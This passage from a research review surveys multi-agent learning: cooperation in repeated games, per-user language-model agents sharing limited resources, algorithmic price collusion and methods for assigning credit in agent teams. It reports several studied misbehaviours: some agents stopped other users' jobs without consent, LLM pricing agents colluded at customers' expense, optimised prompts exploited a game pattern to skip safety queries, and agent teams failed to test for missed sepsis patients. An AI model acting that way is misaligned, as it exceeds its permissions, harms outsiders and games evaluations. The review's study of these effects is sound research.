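Garcia Segura and colleagues also obtained mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, in equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. This matches the earlier finding that one prosocial agent is not enough for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. These experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they do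 not show whether two language-model shapers would push each other towards cooperation as the small sequence models did.

### One agent for each user

People already use much larger models as personal agents, usually without training them for the encounter. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five leading models. In each, the users' requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or places in a clinic's calendar. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages:

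| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time without losing the displaced patient's appointment | 84% | 71% | 95% |

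The details point mostly to poor coordination, although this looks at first like a social dilemma in which every agent takes what it can. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group orders and bookings, one user had a special request. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but it reached that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67%.

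The remedies support this reading. In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers. In the software queue, telling the agents the release manager's priorities helped. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases then succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. None of these changes gave an agent a stake in another user's reward. The remedy for the computing budget comes closer to a change of goals, because it added a team leader instructed to maximise the total value.

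GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good group score does not rule out that one user's agent has overridden another's.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

A group score also leaves out everyone outside the group. If the players are rival shops, cooperating means keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do it without an agreement.

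Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, illustrates the dilemma with a simulated market of four sellers. Each seller earns 0.08 per period at the competitive equilibrium and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price, the one that maximises their joint profit. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 0.34 and reduces each of them to 0.08. In a similar market with two sellers, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners kept prices high, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Lee notes that researchers still dispute such results, because prices can also stay high if the learners explore too little to discover that a cut would be profitable.

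The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee, Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had, as one would expect if the programs had learned to collude. But margins alone are not enough to establish what the programs had learned, so the simulations are needed to show that programs can collude without being instructed to.

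Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices and told them to care about either long-run or immediate profit. The agents did not know the demand function.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
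| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

The effect of impatience fits the condition for Pavlov, since the threat of a later price war cannot deter a seller that cares only about today's profit. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that Q-learners colluded less when they changed prices at different times, especially if they had no memory of earlier prices. Faster algorithms may increase collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in some runs, learners with neural networks reached collusive strategies sooner than Q-learning did.

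Adding a fourth seller or mixing models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies in the four-seller market. When all four sellers used the same Claude model, they captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72% when they all used Gemini. Mixed markets were on average no less collusive than single-model markets, although the one with four different models was less collusive.

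Sellers using the GPT model captured none of the gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away too many customers. A researcher who measured only the sellers' rewards would record a failure to cooperate and miss that buyers were worse off than under successful collusion.

A regulator may want to change the payoffs to prevent cooperation between sellers. Suppose that two sellers face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, and that each pays a fine f in every round in which both keep prices high. Undercutting a Pavlov partner then gains 1 + f now and loses 2 − f in the next round, so a fine above 0.125 makes Pavlov unstable. Grim trigger punishes for much longer and would remain stable under any fine below 0.8. A regulator would also have to distinguish collusion from prices that are high for other reasons, such as rising costs.

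### Which experiments would decide the question

The results so far suggest that selfish learners can cooperate without changes to their payoffs when they meet repeatedly, care about the future and train with suitable partners. No choice of training partners can make cooperation the best response in a single, anonymous prisoner's dilemma. The open question is how often learners fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium but independent owners build the agents.

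A direct test would give several teams the same many-step social dilemma and computing budget, but let each choose its own network, learning rule and starting point. Some teams would train selfish agents against other learners, some would add a pool of varied fixed strategies, and some would use the smallest reward transfer that makes cooperation dominant. The organisers would then pair agents from different teams, add a constant defector and a trained shaper as partners, and let the agents continue learning. If the agents trained with varied pools cooperated as often as those with transfers, and lost no more to the defector and the shaper, changing the payoffs would be unnecessary in such games. If they cooperated only with agents from their own team, the agents' owners would need either a common training pool or an agreement about rewards.

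Researchers could use the scenarios in *Worse Together* to test whether language-model agents do worse than the coordinator because their goals are selfish or because they coordinate poorly. One group of agents would keep serving individual users but get better procedures and reliable messages. Another would keep the original procedures but be told to weigh all users' interests equally. If only the second change closed the gap with the coordinator, the agents' goals would be the main problem. Adding a buyer, or another affected person who has no agent, would show whether the gains come from harming outsiders.

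## Does precise credit beat a shared reward?

In a one-step game, a difference reward and a shared reward push a learner in the same direction on average, so precise credit has to reduce noise enough to justify the extra computation. Precise credit requires either extra runs of the environment or an extra model that estimates what those runs would have produced. A designer could instead use that computing power for more training with the shared reward.

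Precise credit can have only a modest advantage over a shared reward once the runs needed to compute it are counted. In the earlier team of 100 agents who each work or idle, an agent needed about 400 rounds to measure the value of working from a shared reward. With exact difference rewards, one round is enough, but the designer has to replay it once for each agent, which makes 101 runs. In a team of four, the shared reward takes 12 rounds and difference rewards take 5 runs. Precise credit therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of two to four in these examples. The advantage grows if replays take less computation than full runs or if the learner needs more accuracy. It shrinks if the agents' contributions interact, because exact credit then also varies from round to round.

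### How the shared reward caught up

Early results favoured precise credit. Difference rewards with a well-chosen default action beat the shared reward in every version of Wolpert and Tumer's bar problem. Foerster and colleagues reported that COMA outperformed other actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested a much simpler approach, in which every agent received the whole team reward. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In one version, MAPPO, the value estimator also used information from the rest of the team during training.

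MAPPO did at least as well as the value-decomposition method QMIX on most of the 23 StarCraft maps. The gap was widest on hard maps. MAPPO won 94% of its games on the map where 27 marines faced 30, while QMIX won 39%. In a difficult counter-attack drill in simulated football, MAPPO succeeded 77% of the time and QMIX 3%. In two-player Hanabi, MAPPO and VDN scored almost the same, averaging 23.89 and 23.83 points.

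These results show that a shared reward can be enough for strong play. They don't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because QMIX and VDN are forms of Q-learning and differ from PPO in much more than how they divide the reward. The study also didn't test exact difference rewards.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods on tasks without opponents. In the table below, MAA2C is another actor-critic method with a shared reward, and QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across rows.

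| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents on a small grid | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 7 agents on a large grid | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Pressure plates, 6 agents | −547 | −494 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −12,360 |
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen | 287 | 280 | 0 | 87 | 0.2 |
| Cooperative Pong, 2 agents | −0.3 | 13 | 200 | 198 | 1 |

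QMIX and QPLEX did badly in the larger teams, where a shared reward is noisiest and precise credit should help most. But they did far better than the shared-reward methods in Pong, so neither approach is always better. COMA was among the weakest methods overall, although it trained about as quickly as MAA2C. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that few people now use COMA because newer methods tend to outperform it.

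A fairer test keeps PPO and changes only how credit is assigned. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) added a mechanism that estimates which teammates matter to an agent's update and discounts the others. The resulting algorithm tended to outperform both plain MAPPO and COMA. PPO's success with a shared reward therefore doesn't rule out a further gain from better credit assignment.

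### Exact credit and learned credit

COMA's poor record could mean that individual credit is of little use, or that COMA's critic estimates it badly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) separates these explanations with a simulator called FLARE, in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events.

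The exact difference reward compares the fire's spread over one step with and without an agent's water drop or firebreak, using the same random events in both replays. When the replays used independent events, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger.

All runs used MAPPO with the same number of training steps, and each kind of feedback had eight runs. The burn score averages how long each part of the map burned, up to a cap, so lower is better.

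| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The exact reward beat each alternative in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed. When ground crews had to carry water and firebreaks could start from burned ground, its lead over the shared reward grew to about ten percentage points (11.3% against 21.2%).

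The critics' predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credits they assigned to actions were 9 to 42 times larger than those measured by replaying the fire to the end. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 5 and a critic's predictions are off by about 1. The critic explains 96% of the variation, but if an agent's choice changes the return by only 0.1, the error can be ten times as large as the credit. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

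A limit on outputs had also stopped half of the policies trained on learned credit from updating. Removing the limit didn't help (the score was 27.3%), so this fault doesn't explain the result.

Two features of the experiment complicate the case for exact credit. Replaying a step for each agent can take eight extra simulated steps, which the comparison doesn't count. The exact reward also counts only the burning prevented in the current step, so a firebreak placed ahead of the fire gets no credit when the fire reaches it later. In one example fire, crews trained this way favoured attacking the flames directly with water. Part of the gain may therefore come from steering the agents towards a good tactic rather than from reducing noise.

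### A planner and its workers

Exact credit should suit language-model teams because, as Moghaddasi points out, the text written so far determines their state. A designer can therefore restore the text, remove one contribution and let the team finish again.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does something close to this with a method called SHARP. One model, Qwen3-8B, plays every role under different prompts. A planner divides a question into subtasks, workers search the web or run code, and the planner writes the final answer. The team makes eight attempts at each question, and training compares each agent's reward with the rewards for its role in the other attempts.

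The reward has three terms:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × tool use

Every agent receives an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Tool use is a score for making valid tool calls. A worker's credit is the accuracy of the final answer minus its accuracy when the worker's contribution is masked. In one example, a worker found that Ashkenazi Jews made up 92% of the world's Jews in 1931. Without the worker's reply, the planner incorrectly guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

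If all its tool calls are valid, a worker can receive four different rewards:

| Answer with the worker | Answer without the worker | Worker's credit | Worker's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.8 |

The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant λ.

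SHARP was tested on four sets of questions that require searching and reasoning. MATPO, the strongest alternative, also trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single trained agent | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
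| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP's average score is 1.75 points (5.7%) higher than MATPO's. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is over the average of four multi-agent baselines, one of them untrained. More than half of the total gain over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, the only evaluation dataset that also supplied training questions.

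The ablations, which remove parts of the method, give a more direct estimate of what credit adds. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% with no credit term, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both. The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. But the test had only 200 questions, so the gains over no credit are about one, two, and seven or eight more correct answers. The first two gains could easily be chance, and the third is suggestive at best.

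Full credit also raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, which adds about 33 hours over 180 steps on the 64 processors used for training. With a shared reward, the team could have trained for almost twice as many steps in the same time. SHARP offsets some of this extra computation after training, because the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

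### When one worker can replace another

SHARP computes each worker's credit by removing only that worker from the full team. This is a difference reward, although the paper calls it Shapley-based, and it gives a worker no credit for help that another worker also provided.

In the earlier game with a planner and two interchangeable workers, both workers therefore receive zero credit. SHARP also gives the planner zero, because it sets the planner's credit to the average of the workers' credits, whereas an ordinary difference reward would give the planner 1.

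Zero credit doesn't mislead the workers, but the planner's credit can lead it to send too few of them. Suppose each worker finds a necessary fact with probability 0.8. With one worker, the team is right 80% of the time and the planner's average credit is 0.8λ. With two, the team is right 96% of the time, but a worker earns credit only when the other fails, so the planner's average credit falls to 0.16λ. Once λ exceeds 1/4, the planner earns more by sending one worker, even though the team makes five times as many mistakes.

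The paper's measurements of teamwork are similarly ambiguous. SHARP raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.0% to 13.0% and reduced the share with negative credit from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than four fifths of calls still received zero credit. The paper suggests that many of these were redundant or neutral, but some may have found a fact that another call also found, or done good work on a question that the team got wrong for other reasons.

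### Credit from the dialogue

A rule that only divides up the team's reward has nothing to divide after a failed attempt. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose separate rules for success and failure. After a success, Shapley values divide the score among the agents, and a judge labels each message as advancing an agent's contribution, opposing it or doing neither. After a failure, the method locates the first error, penalises harmful steps and rewards later attempts to repair the damage.

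The proposal is untested, and the rewards for an agent's messages don't always add up to its Shapley value, although Yang and colleagues state that they do. If an agent with a value of 0.6 sends one helpful message and one opposing message, the formula gives the messages 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero. The earlier example of the two tools also contradicts their argument that an agent can't increase its Shapley share by harming the team.

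*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids replays. A language model traces each part of the final answer back through the recorded dialogue to the messages that supplied it. The method then lists the smallest groups of agents whose messages would have been enough to supply the answer, and computes Shapley values from that list. If the list contains two groups, each made up of the planner and one worker, the values are the same as those found earlier, 2/3 for the planner and 1/6 for each worker.

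In a medical question-answering team of three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation, and the two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81. But a dialogue shows where a fact came from, not what would have happened without it. A planner may quote a worker on a question the planner would have answered correctly anyway. Jiang and colleagues found agents whose contribution to the text differed from the harm their failure would cause. Their experiments test only the attribution, so they don't show whether teams learn better from it.

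Credit can also be given as written advice. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), a central language model reads a whole attempt and explains how each agent helped or hurt the result. Other model calls turn these explanations into changes to each agent's prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

After five rounds, LangMARL scored 56.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 53.8% for the best alternative. Its lead was larger in Pistonball, where a row of pistons must move a ball. There it grew from 3.7 points with 10 pistons to 8.6 with 20, as one would expect if individual credit matters more in larger teams. Yao and colleagues also found that performance fell when they replaced individual credit with a shared reward. However, in every attempt LangMARL uses one model call per agent to write an explanation and another to propose a change. With 20 pistons that makes 40 calls,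 so part of the advantage may come from extra computing. Also, nobody checked the explanations against replays, and the FLARE critics show that plausible credit can be far from measured credit.

### Rewards for useful information

MARSHAL, the game-trained model from an earlier section, divides credit among turns. CoSIR goes further and scores individual statements and questions. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to four agents choose the best of four options by adding up ratings in a table. Each agent saw only part of the table and could share ratings or ask for them.

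A program calculates how likely each agent should think the correct option is, given the ratings it has. The value of a message is

value = Σ log₂(probability after / probability before)

where the sum runs over the agents that receive it. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth 2 bits. Repeating a known rating is worth nothing, and inventing one incurs a penalty. A question earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth. Agents also receive rewards for choosing well and adding correctly in private.

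Chen and colleagues compared this with training in the same environment using only the team's final result as the reward. They then tested both on seven new tasks.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the team result | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

These averages come from the paper's totals. CoSIR's lead of about 3 to 3.5 points over the team reward is good evidence that detailed feedback helps language models cooperate. But the private rewards also teach the agents to calculate and choose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precise credit. The method needs a training task in which a program has access to every relevant fact. Agents trained with it ignored teammates' messages in 22.8% of conversations instead of 26.3%, but the share in which they withheld information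 didn't fall.

### Effort that the team reward can miss

An agent may skip useful work that is a burden to it and mainly helps another agent. Economists call this problem moral hazard when others can't observe the effort. Suppose a worker's effort lowers its own payoff by 0.6 and adds 1 to the team's result, but only with a planner's help. Under the Shapley value, the worker receives 1/2 for the effort, which is less than 0.6, so it does better by idling. The full team reward and the difference reward both increase by 1, so under either of them the worker does better by making the effort. A rule that divides a fixed total can therefore discourage effort that an undivided shared reward would encourage.

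*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests how the division of a team reward affects behavior, using a game in which two agents must each avoid an unsafe option that only the other can identify. To identify it, an agent must make a query, which carries a penalty of 0.10 and requires giving up a local reward. In one test, querying raised an agent's own payoff only if its share of the team reward exceeded 45%. When Malenfant varied the penalty and the share, GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below the threshold and always did just above it. Claude Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, so models differ in how much the division of reward affects them.

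Malenfant then used an automatic method to optimize the models' prompts for game score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option with the highest visible value had always been the unsafe one, and the new prompt exploited this pattern. Under the game's scoring formula, a team that queries and then chooses correctly scores 0.55, while one that uses the pattern and keeps its local rewards can score 1. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero.

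More precise credit would not have prevented this by itself. While the pattern held, removing a query changed nothing, so a difference reward would correctly have given the query no credit. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, pairs cases that look the same but have different unsafe options, and replays each case with and without the query. Queries then have measurable value, and the resulting policies kept querying under all three patterns. The smaller open models still often failed to use the information they received.

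In larger teams, useful work can also go undone because nobody is assigned to it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and keeping costs low, but no program could do both.

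The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent, and 36 points lower for teams of Claude Opus 4.7. For two older models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap on a second task, a news recommender.

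Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and it is hard to correct with a reward. If the designer rewards programmers for finishing their own modules, they get nothing for testing the whole program. A shared reward for the final result would encourage testing, but only if that result includes missed patients. Difference rewards give zero to everyone who failed to test, because removing any one idle programmer doesn't change the result. Training could still teach programmers to test if one of them occasionally tried it and got credit for it.

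The researchers changed the agents' instructions without training them. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer a written safety specification and responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Ordinary peer review was not reliable. For some omissions, it may therefore be easier to assign the task than to work out which agent to blame.

### A comparison at equal cost

The results so far favour exact credit where replays take little compute, and they give little reason to trust a learned critic to assign credit just because it predicts the team's return. For language-model teams, it is still unclear whether precise credit helps more than extra training with a shared reward.

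Researchers could test this by training the same planner and workers separately with a shared reward, single-worker removal, sampled Shapley values and dialogue-based credit. Each method would have the same budget, covering all generated text, replays and judging, and the shared-reward team would use what it saves for more questions and attempts. The test would include teams of different sizes, tasks where workers duplicate one another and tasks where each holds a necessary fact. It would also need several training runs per method and far more than 200 test questions, because at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions and 0.7 with 5,000.

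If the shared reward worked as well as individual credit in small teams but worse in large ones, only large teams would need individual credit. If Shapley values beat single-worker removal only on tasks where workers duplicate one another's work, designers could reserve Shapley values, which take more computing, for those tasks. If the shared reward matched every alternative in all cases, the gains reported for SHARP and LangMARL would probably come from extra computing.
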